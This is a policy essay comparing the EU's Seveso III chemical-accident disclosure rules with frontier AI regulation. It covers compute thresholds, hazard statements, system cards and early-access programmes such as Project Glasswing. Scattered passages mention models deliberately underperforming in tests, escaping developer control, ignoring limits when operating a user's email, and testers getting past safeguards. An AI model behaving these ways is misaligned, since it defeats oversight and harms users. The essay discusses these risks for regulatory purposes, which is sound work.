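Seveso III has no revenue test. A struggling warehouse with 30 tonnes of chlorine must give the public the same information as a profitable one, because the gas is equally poisonous. Legislators can defend a revenue test for AI developers as a way to spare small companies paperwork costs, but few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The test is most likely to spare start-ups that have raised billions from investors but don't yet sell much. These start-ups could be as capable as their larger rivals, and possibly less experienced in safety.

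None of these laws adds up a developer's models the way Seveso III adds up the substances at a site. In California, training two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each doesn't make a company a frontier developer. This seems reasonable, because two moderately capable models don't usually amount to one very capable model, whereas two toxic gases can escape in the same accident. For AI, the total that matters is the compute used on a single model, from the first training run through every later round. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines covers training compute. If a developer makes a smaller version by compressing a model, or by training a new one on its outputs, the original's compute counts toward the smaller version too, Technology's Legal Edge reports.

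### A public list of models

A resident can find out whether a nearby site comes under Seveso III, because every site's public statement must include its legal status. Article 52 of the AI Act similarly requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information.

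No official list appears to be public as of early December 2026. The European Commission's July announcement that enforcement was about to begin, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers but doesn't mention a list. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined even to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

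The Commission must have some kind of working list of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and that developers of these models got extra questions about their additional duties. Officials can't send those questions without deciding which developers should get them. Publishing the names of the models would reveal very little, since most of their developers advertise them.

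The harder problem is deciding what counts as one entry. A chemical site can be identified by its address, but a developer may sell a dozen variants of a model under similar names. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the training-data summaries that every general-purpose model must have. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that it was often unclear which models a summary covered. Google published one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones, which often showed important differences within a family.

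AIAL also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be legitimate if one model is built on the other, but outsiders can't check. The count of 20 missing summaries therefore depends partly on what the researchers counted as a separate model. An official list giving each model's name, its variants, the date of classification and the reason for it would settle most such questions and let readers notice when a model lacks a report it should have.

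### Where compute is a weaker guide than tonnage

Like tonnage, compute has the important advantage that a company knows the figure in advance. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test a model for dangerous abilities until at least part of the training is done. Compute is also harder to dispute than a test score. These advantages make it a sensible first filter.

Training compute is a less reliable measure of hazard than the quantity of a chemical. Fifteen tonnes of chlorine will be as toxic next year as they are now, but a model can become more capable after its main training run, through better tools, more time to work on each problem, or further training that uses comparatively little compute. Developers also learn to train more capable models with the same compute, so a model just under the threshold today may be more dangerous than one just over it two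 years ago. Reducing a warehouse's chlorine stock to stay below a threshold reduces the danger, but scaling down a training run to stay below 10^26 operations may not reduce it at all.

The European Commission can correct for this by changing the compute threshold without a new act of Parliament, or by designating individual models below it. Between September 2024 and June 2025, experts convened by the European Commission (2025) worked on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk. This flexibility means companies can't be sure whether their models will fall into that category. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and so makes uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it. Chemical operators can be much more certain of their status because they can check the quantities they hold against the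 thresholds in Annex I.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, and no authority can keep a register of everyone who runs one. The AI Act covers developers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). But AIAL found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although several others had recently released capable models. The best a law can do here is require the original developer to disclose, which works only if that developer complies.

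The most serious gap concerns models that a company never releases. These may be its most hazardous models, because they can be newer than anything on sale, may not yet have all their safeguards, and may have access to the company's own code and computers. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

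The scope of this exclusion is open to argument. If a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next public one, a regulator could say that the internal model has become essential to a product, while the company could say that this use is plainly research and development. A developer that intends to sell a model may have to notify the Commission during training, but one that intends to keep a model to itself has a good argument that it need not notify anyone.

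California and New York avoid this gap, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it sells the model. Their weak point is the revenue test, since a company that keeps its best model in-house and earns little stays out of the upper tier.

Seveso III applies to dangerous substances whether or not the operator sells them. It counts substances an operator uses up in its own processes and even by-products of an accident, such as the dioxin at ICMESA. An equivalent rule for AI would count every model a company has trained above the threshold and put it on a register, at least a confidential one, from the day the company started using it.

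## Writing the public hazard statement

Annex V of Seveso III, *Items of information to the public*, lists what the public statement for a registered site must contain. It requires seven items for every site and four more for upper-tier sites.

### Annex V, item by item

The table below gives all eleven items for the invented company with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 90 tonnes of other acutely toxic substances. The plant details are also invented.

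| Annex V item | Entry for the chemical site |
|---|---|
| **Every site** | |
| Operator's name and the site's address | The company's trade name and the street address of the plant |
| Confirmation that the Seveso rules apply and that the authority has the notification or safety report | "This is an upper-tier Seveso site. We have sent the authority our safety report." |
| The activity, in simple terms | "We store chemicals and deliver them to waterworks and factories." |
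| The dangerous substances and their main dangers | "Chlorine, a yellow-green gas that burns the eyes and lungs and can kill. Other chemicals that can poison people after one brief exposure." |
| How the public will hear of an accident, and what to do | "A siren that rises and falls for one minute. Go indoors, shut doors and windows, turn off ventilation and listen to local radio." |
| Date of the last official visit, and where to learn more about it | "14 April 2026. The inspectorate can give you further details on request." |
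| Where to find further information | A telephone number, an email address and the authority's website |
| **Upper-tier sites only** | |
| The hazards, their possible effects, the main types of accident and the control measures | "A leaking tank or hose could release a cloud of poisonous gas. Close to the plant it could kill. Further away it could cause coughing and sore eyes. Water from fighting a fire could kill fish in the river. Gas detectors close the valves automatically, and the chlorine tanks stand inside a sealed building." |
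| Confirmation that the operator must prepare for accidents and work with the emergency services | "The law requires us to plan for accidents on the site together with the fire service." |
| Information from the emergency plan for the surrounding area | "Police will close nearby roads. Do not collect children from school, because staff will keep them indoors. Follow the instructions of the emergency services." |
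| Whether an accident could affect a neighbouring country | "No. The site is far from any border." |

The information Annex V requires would fit on two sides of a leaflet, and a resident could act on it. But the company does not have to give the quantity of any substance, how far a gas cloud could travel or the likelihood of an accident. It must give the date of the last official visit but not what the inspectors found. Two of the entries only confirm that a legal duty exists, so a resident learns that the company had to write a safety report but not whether the authority thought it was any good.

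The directive lists chlorine by name, so the company must call it chlorine. For substances that the directive covers only by hazard class, the company may give a generic name or just the class. The 90 tonnes fall into this group, so about 86 per cent of the toxic stock by weight can appear without a specific name. "Acutely toxic, class H2" is harder for readers to understand than the name of a chemical they can look up.

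Annex V also lets a published statement link to the advice on what to do in an accident instead of including it. People living near a lower-tier site may never get a leaflet, so they could have only the link, which won't help them much once the siren has started.

### One form with two columns

The directive leaves each country to decide who writes the text. In 14 of the 25 countries that Struckl and Wood compared, the operator publishes the information, alone or with an authority. In the other 11, an authority publishes it, using information the operator supplies.

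One country uses a single form both for the operator's notification to the authority and for the public text. The form separates public from non-public information. The public can see the names or hazard classes of dangerous substances and the date of the last inspection, but not the maximum amounts or the inspection report. The form also treats "geographical location" as non-public, which probably means exact coordinates, since Annex V makes the address public. Upper-tier operators complete further entries on accident scenarios, safety measures and emergencies. All the answers go into one database, where the public can open only the public sections.

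For the invented site, the public column would list chlorine but not the quantity, 15 tonnes, so a resident couldn't repeat the sum, 0.60 + 0.45, that put the site in the upper tier. To do that, they would have to request the inventory of substances, and the authority may withhold parts of it.

The single form lets an official quickly see whether an operator has left an entry blank, and the regulator's version and the public's version can't easily diverge. But it also means operators write for a regulator first and for their neighbours second. Struckl and Wood report that technical experts generally prepare the information, and they doubt that the public can follow text that makes sense to inspectors and industry staff. Their findings come from a series of workshops with inspectors. None of the inspectors specifically mentioned a role for communications specialists, and several said they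 gave no guidance on content.

The inspectors also had to choose between giving more information, to be transparent, and giving less, to avoid frightening people too much. A better reason for leaving things out is that people are less likely to finish a long text or remember it in an emergency. Fear is a weak reason, since a neighbour who doesn't know that the gas can kill has less reason to shut the windows. Struckl and Wood advise authorities to explain why the information matters but to include only what people need to know. Annex V eases this choice by requiring an entry on where to find more information, so a short text can lead to a longer one.

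They also suggest that companies write parts of the safety report in plain language from the start, so that the public text can reuse them. Large firms often have communications staff who could help. These staff may be tempted to play down the danger, but the inspector who assesses the safety report would see the same wording and could object.

### The same statement for an AI model

Suppose the invented developer sells its model as a chatbot and lets businesses connect it to their own software. The draft below follows Annex V item by item. The test and its results are invented.

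| Annex V item, adapted | Entry for the model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The developer's name and address, and the name of every version on offer | Easily |
| Legal status | "A general-purpose model with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. We have sent the AI Office our report on it." | Easily |
| Purpose, in simple terms | "Answers questions, writes text and computer code, and operates other software for the user." | Easily |
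| Dangerous abilities, in place of substances | "Can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Can explain laboratory methods that someone could use to make a weapon." | Needs a new form |
| Warning and what to do | "We have no alarm and no specific advice for the public." | Empty |
| Date of the last external test, in place of the last official visit | "Outside testers examined this version in October 2026. Their report is on our website." | Easily |
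| Further information | Links to the safety framework and the model report, and a contact address | Easily |
| Hazards, scenarios and safeguards | "A criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients could miss urgent treatment. We train the model to refuse such requests, and a separate filter blocks many others. In October, testers got past both in 2 of 40 attempts." | Needs a new form |
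| Preparation for accidents | "The law requires us to report serious incidents to the AI Office." | Needs a new form |
| Emergency plan for the surrounding area | "We know of no public plan for an accident involving this model." | Empty |
| Other countries | "An accident could harm people in any country." | Easily, but it would be the same for almost every model |

Developers already publish most of the facts needed for the easy entries. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one model as meant for a customer's hardest projects and the other for everyday work. A regulator would want less promotional wording, but the information is there. The date of an external test is also easy to give, although developers usually choose their own testers, whereas Seveso inspectors come from the authority.

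Dangerous abilities are harder to describe. A chemical company can look up its substances in the hazard classes of Annex I. The nearest equivalent for AI is a list in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large-scale cyber attacks
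- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

These headings are about as informative as "acutely toxic". Readers also need some idea of how strong a dangerous ability is, but abilities have no common unit, as chemical quantities have the tonne. The best available substitute is a test result described in plain words, with enough context for readers to judge it.

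The safeguards entry needs a new form because a model's safeguards work differently from a sealed building. Developers train the model to refuse, filter requests and check who the customer is, and the strength of these safeguards depends partly on the inventiveness of people trying to get past them. Under the code, the full report to the AI Office must describe the limitations of each safeguard. A public entry can be much shorter, but it should at least include whether outside testers got past the safeguards and whether some customers can use the model without them. It should not describe how the testers got past them.

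The two empty entries are the ones a chemical site's neighbours would need most. None of the four AI regimes requires a public authority to write an emergency plan for a model. A developer could put general advice there, such as keeping software up to date, but that advice applies whether or not the model exists. It would be better for the law to require the heading and let the developer write that it has nothing to put under it. Legislators and emergency planners could then see the gap in every statement.

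### What current system cards contain

Developers' system cards are far longer than a leaflet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued on 3 September, the assessment of the most severe risks begins on page 71, after pages on topics such as health advice, invented facts, whether the model obeys restrictions, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. The section on OpenAI's internal use of the model takes up less than a page.

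By November OpenAI had changed the order. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the severe risks straight after an overview and short sections on training and internal use. It also groups tests by the risk level they help to decide, so the tests behind a "Critical" cyber rating have their own heading. This is an improvement for readers who know what they are looking for.

Both September cards open with a summary, which is the part closest to a public hazard statement. Anthropic's explains in a few sentences that Fable and Mythos are one model in two forms and that Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI posted a numbered safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on its website. It describes a "Pareto improvement", an economist's term for doing better on one measure without doing worse on another, and calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk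 scenarios" than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who doesn't know how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was learns little from that comparison, just as a resident would learn little from a chemical company's assurance that its new tank is safer than its old one.

System cards are long partly because they have more than one purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in the review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observes that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look as a reader would expect. That makes a system card more like a Seveso safety report than an Annex V statement. AI companies publish their system cards to everyone, while a chemical plant's neighbours have to request the plant's safety report. But no law sets a short, fixed list of hazard entries for AI companies to fill in as well.

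The cards describe accident scenarios in much more detail than Annex V requires. OpenAI's November card has a section on how people might misuse the model for biological and chemical harm. For Claude Mythos 5.2, also released in November, Anthropic ran exercises in which participants had 16 hours and the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a task on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

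Very few lay readers could tell whether these results are alarming. A public entry based on them might read: "The model does weeks of specialist desk research in hours. So far, none of the plans people have made with it have looked likely to work." This omits nearly all the detail but keeps the two facts a reader would want.

The cards also cover the risk that remains after safeguards, which Annex V leaves out. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5.2, meaning behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions, as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed but disputed the company's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score in the biology tests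 would have crossed its next threshold. Chemical operators don't have this problem because the thresholds for their tiers are public, such as 25 tonnes for chlorine.

Companies' ratings are also easy to confuse. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings describe what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the harm the company still expects. For a chemical site, this is the difference between how poisonous chlorine is and how likely the tank is to leak. Someone who compared "Critical" with "low" would probably conclude that OpenAI's models were far more dangerous to the public, which the ratings don't show. A statutory form could prevent this mistake by having separate entries for capability and expected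 harm.

### Why a model's hazard has no fixed name

The abilities that testers find in a model depend heavily on how hard they try to draw them out, whereas chlorine is equally poisonous whoever tests it. Researchers call this effort elicitation. Testers can give a model more time on each problem, better tools, further training or more carefully worded instructions. The EU code requires signatories to try at least as hard as the people who would realistically try to misuse the model, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming during a test. Even so, a test can show only the minimum a model can do, because someone with a better method may get more out of it a month later.

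Developers therefore sometimes have to describe a hazard before they are sure of it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. A warehouse manager can check what is in a tank, and so can usually name the chemical with certainty. OpenAI's wording was still useful to the public because it gave early notice, whereas a statement limited to definite entries would have been empty that week.

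What a model can do also depends on what it is connected to and who is using it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI notes that these results came with a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, not with the ordinary product. The 100 per cent score is a fair measure of the model's ability, but not of what a customer can do with the standard version.

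Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A single entry for "the model" would overstate the hazard of Fable or understate that of Mythos. The EU code deals with this by treating a model as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least protected and the most widely used.

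Chemical hazards can change too, as the dioxin at ICMESA showed, but an operator can use known chemistry to work out what a runaway reaction might produce. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will do with a tool it hasn't yet been connected to.

A workable entry would name the ability, the model version, the date, the tools and time that testers allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. This much detail could easily make the entry unreadable, so a plain sentence about the ability should come first, followed by the conditions. For an ability such as breaking into computer networks, the form could have one line for the strongest version that any customer can get and another for the version on general sale. The first line would work like the Seveso rule that operators count the largest stock of dangerous substances they are likely to hold.

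The entries would also need updating much more often than a leaflet sent every five years. Under the EU code, signatories must revise the full report when a model gains tools or computing power that materially change the risk, or when better test methods show that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. For their most capable models, they must normally send the AI Office an update at least every six months. The public may need some corrections sooner. OpenAI revised the online version of its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card's public change log gives the date of the revision, so readers of the first version could find out what was new. A statement about a model should also have a change log, although Annex V doesn't require one.

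## Reaching the people who could be harmed

A public hazard statement helps only the people who look for it. For upper-tier sites, Seveso III therefore also requires the operator or an authority to send out information.

### Who receives the information

Article 14, *Information to the public*, covers "all persons likely to be affected by a major accident". They must receive clear advice on safety measures and on what to do in an accident, along with everything in the public hazard statement. People living near the invented chlorine site should therefore learn that a hose could leak and that they should shut their windows if it does. The sender must repeat the information at least every five years and update it when the site changes significantly. Struckl and Wood report that at least one country has shortened the interval to three years, and they recommend sending the same information to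 people near lower-tier sites.

Every building and area of public use must also receive the information, including schools and hospitals. Their staff make decisions, such as whether to keep several hundred children indoors, for people who can't easily protect themselves. People passing through are harder to reach. Struckl and Wood mention visitors to sports grounds and customers of shopping centres, who are unlikely to have read a local website. A poster at the venue might reach them. The Joint Research Centre's *Emergency Response Planning for Chemical Accident Hazards*, which reports on a 2012 workshop of inspectors, describes posters in French schools and museums, as well as flyers and open days at Seveso sites. In France the operator pays for the campaign, and mayors and the state's local representatives organise it.

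The phrase "likely to be affected" leaves a lot to interpretation. Nobody knows before an accident which way the wind will blow, so planners include everyone any plausible version of the accident might reach, though a real one would affect only some of them. "Affected" can also mean more than injured. According to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau's *Emergency Planning for Chemical Accident Hazards*, Ireland deliberately draws its outer zone to include people who might only lose their electricity or telephone service, or who live close enough to be worried.

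### From a tank of chlorine to a list of addresses

Planners usually draw a map to decide who is likely to be affected. The public information zone is the area whose residents get the information. For the invented site with 15 tonnes of chlorine, a planner would work through five steps.

1. **Choose an accident.** In the absolute worst case, all 15 tonnes escape at once. Most countries use the "most conceivable worst case", which is unlikely but plausible, such as a broken hose. The planner also has to decide whether to assume that the safeguards work. Some authorities count passive safeguards, such as a sealed building, but not active ones, such as valves that have to close.
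2. **Model the release.** Software estimates how far the gas would travel, given the size of the leak, the temperature and the weather. Until 2009, Ireland could use a ten-minute release from a chlorine cylinder, with a wind of 5 metres per second.
3. **Set a harm level.** The Irish method used half of a "dangerous dose". A full dangerous dose severely distresses almost everyone, sends many people to a doctor and might kill the most susceptible, about 1 per cent of all those exposed.
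4. **Draw the distance.** Because the wind could come from any direction, the planner draws a circle around the plant, although one cloud would cover only part of it.
5. **List who is inside.** The list includes homes, schools, hospitals and businesses. They may lie in several municipalities, which then have to cooperate.

Published hazard distances for chlorine releases differ greatly. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog about American chemical sites, compared two editions of guidance from the Chlorine Institute, an industry body, with RMP*Comp, a calculator for the US government's Risk Management Program. One release it lists, of 17 US tons (about 15.4 tonnes), is almost exactly the stock at the invented site. The last column below assumes 1,000 residents per square kilometre.

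| Method | Distance for 17 American tons | People inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Newer guidance, to 3 parts per million | 0.57 km | About 1,000 |
| RMP*Comp, to its own harm level | 17.7 km | About 1 million |
| Older guidance, to 3 parts per million | 37 km | About 4.3 million |

Both editions of the guidance assume that the air and liquid chlorine are at 25°C and the relative humidity is 50 per cent, so those conditions can't explain why the older distance is 65 times the newer one. The harm level matters much less. At 20 parts per million instead of 3, the older distance falls to 12.7 km and the newer one to 0.35 km. The Chlorine Institute cautions that the assumptions the American government prescribes for such scenarios are highly unlikely to occur in most cases. Self-interest alone is a poor explanation for the change, because the Institute, an industry body with an interest in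 short distances, also published the long ones.

A small leak can also reach a long way. AWN Consulting's *Major Emergency Management Guidance for Seveso III Establishments*, which sets out the concerns of Irish operators, gives the example of a one-tonne drum of chlorine leaking through a 10-millimetre hole. The gas would exceed a harm level called AEGL-2 more than 7 km from the leak. AWN equates this level with reversible health effects, but the American definition of AEGL-2 covers irreversible or other serious, long-lasting harm and difficulty escaping. Irish guidance for emergency planners calls for the distance to a lower level, at which people notice only discomfort or irritation, but AWN's software couldn't calculate that distance.

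Operators reasonably worry about how the public would react to maps showing such distances, because people may read a line on a map as the edge of a lethal area. This concern is a weaker argument against sending people a leaflet. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) notes that some toxic gases smell strongly well beyond the distance at which they are harmful, so people outside the harmful area may need information and reassurance prepared in advance.

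In 2009 Ireland replaced its method with one based on risk. The zone now extends to the line where a person's chance of being killed by an accident at the site is 1 in 10 million per year. Because this method considers an accident's likelihood as well as its reach, a very rare accident with a long reach adds little to the zone. That makes sense for deciding where to build houses, which is why Ireland first adopted risk-based maps. It is less suitable for leaflets, because they are cheap and their advice matters only once an accident has happened. Most countries still base the zone on consequences.

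Operators have a lot of influence over the size of the zone. In 16 of the 25 countries in Struckl and Wood's survey, the operator's analysis determines who is likely to be affected. In the other nine, an authority decides, and in three of those it uses only its own information. (These counts come from the survey's table. The accompanying text gives 17 operator-led countries, which would bring the total to 26.) An operator that pays for the leaflets and would prefer its neighbours not to worry has a reason to choose a smaller zone, and the chlorine figures suggest how much its choice of model could shrink it. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau says authorities must generally check that the calculations are reasonable and use recognised methods. Britain's 1999 rules, in *Provision of information to the public*, were stricter, because the authority told the operator which area to cover.

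### Why a leaflet would do little about AI risks

Sending information to a chemical site's neighbours makes sense because the people at risk are within a definable area, there is usually some time between the alarm and the harm, and people can do something useful in that time. The main argument against a similar duty for frontier developers is that AI risks are not confined to an area, come without warning, and leave ordinary people no way to protect themselves. This argument is mostly right, but it applies more to some of the four systemic risks in the EU code than to others.

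Suppose a criminal used the invented developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The people harmed would be the hospital's patients, a bounded group that nobody could identify until the criminal had chosen a hospital. They would probably get no warning, and they couldn't repair the computers. People can protect their own devices by installing updates, but sometimes no update exists. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research on flaws that attackers were already using when they were detected. Half of these flaws still had no fix nine days later.

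An engineered virus would have no clear boundary either, because it could spread from anywhere. People the outbreak had not yet reached would still have some time to protect themselves by staying at home, wearing masks or getting vaccinated if a vaccine existed. But the right advice would depend on the virus, regardless of which model had helped to make it, and health authorities could give it only as a warning once the outbreak had begun.

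Manipulation comes closer to meeting the first two conditions. The voters in an election are a known group, and the date of the vote is public. But they have no good way to protect themselves, because a well-made false message looks like a true one, and a general warning to be suspicious could make them distrust accurate news too. Loss of control fits worst, because most people could not recognise that a model had escaped its developer's control or shut it down.

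Learning about a particular model would not change what an ordinary person should do about any of these risks. A leaflet about the model would therefore repeat general advice, such as checking where a news story came from, or frighten people without helping them. People may still have a right to know about the danger, but a published statement can satisfy that right without a mailing to every household.

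The developer's own users are an exception. Suppose the developer discovers that its model sometimes ignores limits when it operates a user's email account. The developer knows who its users are and how to contact them, and they can disconnect the account, so a duty to tell them directly would be reasonable.

### Organisations that could act instead

A better reply is that the people at risk don't have to receive the information themselves. Seveso III already relies on others to act for them. A school gets the information so that its staff can protect the pupils. Under Article 9, operators in a domino group exchange information so that each can account for the others' hazards in its own safety and emergency plans. A neighbouring warehouse, for example, might move its fuel away from the shared fence. The Joint Research Centre points out that an authority's emergency plan must also include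 arrangements for informing neighbouring sites that the regime does not otherwise cover.

These recipients are few enough to list, employ people whose job includes safety, and can make changes before an accident happens. Several kinds of organisation could fill the same role for AI.

| Organisation | How to find them | What they could do with early notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers and network defenders | Lists of widely used software and its suppliers | Find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same ability |
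| Hospitals | National registers | Keep tested backups and practise working without computers |
| Power and water utilities | National registers | Take control systems off the internet and practise manual operation |
| DNA-synthesis firms, which make DNA to order | Trade bodies and direct contact | Check orders and customers more strictly |
| Businesses that build on the model | The developer's customer records | Limit what the model may do, or delay an upgrade |

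A regulator in the EU could build on existing work and law. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, assesses how well prepared each highly critical sector is, using the list of sectors in the NIS2 directive, an existing EU law. The AI Act's duty to inform businesses that build on a model also provides a partial legal basis for the last row of the table.

Developers could also warn people about the other risks, though some of those warned could do less. Social media companies and election officials could look for coordinated false accounts before a vote, but they would struggle to stop a persuasive lie that real people were repeating. If a model escaped its developer's control, companies that rent out large computers could look for copies and shut them down. DNA-synthesis firms seem the most promising recipients outside cybersecurity, because a dangerous order has to pass through a firm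 that can refuse it. These firms could also tighten their checks without learning which laboratory steps the model explains well.

Listing organisations is easier than making sure they can act on a warning. A chemical plant's neighbours in a domino group have their own safety staff, but many smaller American water utilities lack the staff and money to improve their defences, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). heise online's *Cybersecurity* describes similar shortages in hospitals. A technical notice about a model's new ability would be of little use to a utility whose staff have no time to read it.

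### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something like this, though no law required it. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large cyber attacks more likely. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing, which it described as "a head start". The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

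Most of the first Project Glasswing partners were software makers, not hospitals or utilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is roughly how a planner draws an impact zone around a factory, but applied to software.

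Mosk's study is the best evidence on whether the head start worked. It uses about 177,000 software flaws publicly disclosed from January 2024 to October 2026 to compare 13 firms with early access (the launch partners and IBM) with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and, until May 2026, with 26 large firms from other countries. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

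Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so the extra disclosures could have done harm. Mosk found no evidence that they did. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These numbers rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The programme also seems to have helped other companies. Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

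*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. It examines Anthropic's public record of flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software, the freely shared code that most other software depends on. By 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related scanning service that Anthropic launched in October.

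KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that this record leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. It also seems incomplete for open-source software, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. Even so, Mosk's results are compatible with VulnCheck's. Large companies with their own security teams could keep up with the extra work, while open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, received reports faster than they could check them.

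In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the limit on progress. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced a programme that sends engineers to help operators of power, water and transport systems. That is closer to what a small utility needs, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody installs the fix. Mosk's data show when a company issues a fix, but not when its customers install it.

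The head start was also short. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for the strongest OpenAI model of the time, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 five months later. In five months, Microsoft can issue several of its monthly rounds of fixes, but a water company may not be able to replace an old control system. To give such organisations enough time, a developer would need to notify them when it expects a model to gain an ability, before the model is ready.

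An important difference between Project Glasswing and Article 9 is that Anthropic, not a public authority, chose who was protected. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported after the launch that, to its knowledge, no EU institution had access to the model, although the American and British central banks had received briefings. ENISA joined later, according to Techzine, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese and Russian firms throughout, for obvious security reasons, but this gave people who use those firms' products, wherever they live, less protection. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking outsiders to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

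A legal duty could correct this without requiring developers to hand over their most powerful models. A public authority would keep the list of organisations, and the developer would have to notify those on it before releasing a model with a materially stronger dangerous ability. A hospital's notice would need to describe the kind of attack to expect, the date by which criminals might have a similar ability, and the precautions to take first. Software makers would need more, including access to the model in some cases. A change in the model should trigger each notice, as it already triggers revisions of the full report under the EU code.

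The evidence for this approach comes entirely from cybersecurity, where recipients could use the same model to find and repair the weaknesses it exposed. DNA-synthesis firms would have to rely on better screening instead. Before legislators extend the duty to biology, it would be sensible to run a trial with a few of these firms, using test orders to see whether early notice helps them catch more dangerous requests.

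## Giving the public a right to ask

A school or a water company gets a warning only if someone has put it on a list. People the planners didn't think of need another way to find out. In Europe, the Aarhus Convention lets them ask for environmental information.

### How a request works

The convention, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), requires public authorities to give environmental information to anyone who requests it. The European Union's *Directive 2003/4/EC* (2003) turns this into detailed rules for the member states. Applicants can be people, companies or associations of any nationality, and they don't have to give a reason. For example, a student in Oslo can ask a Spanish town hall about the local river.

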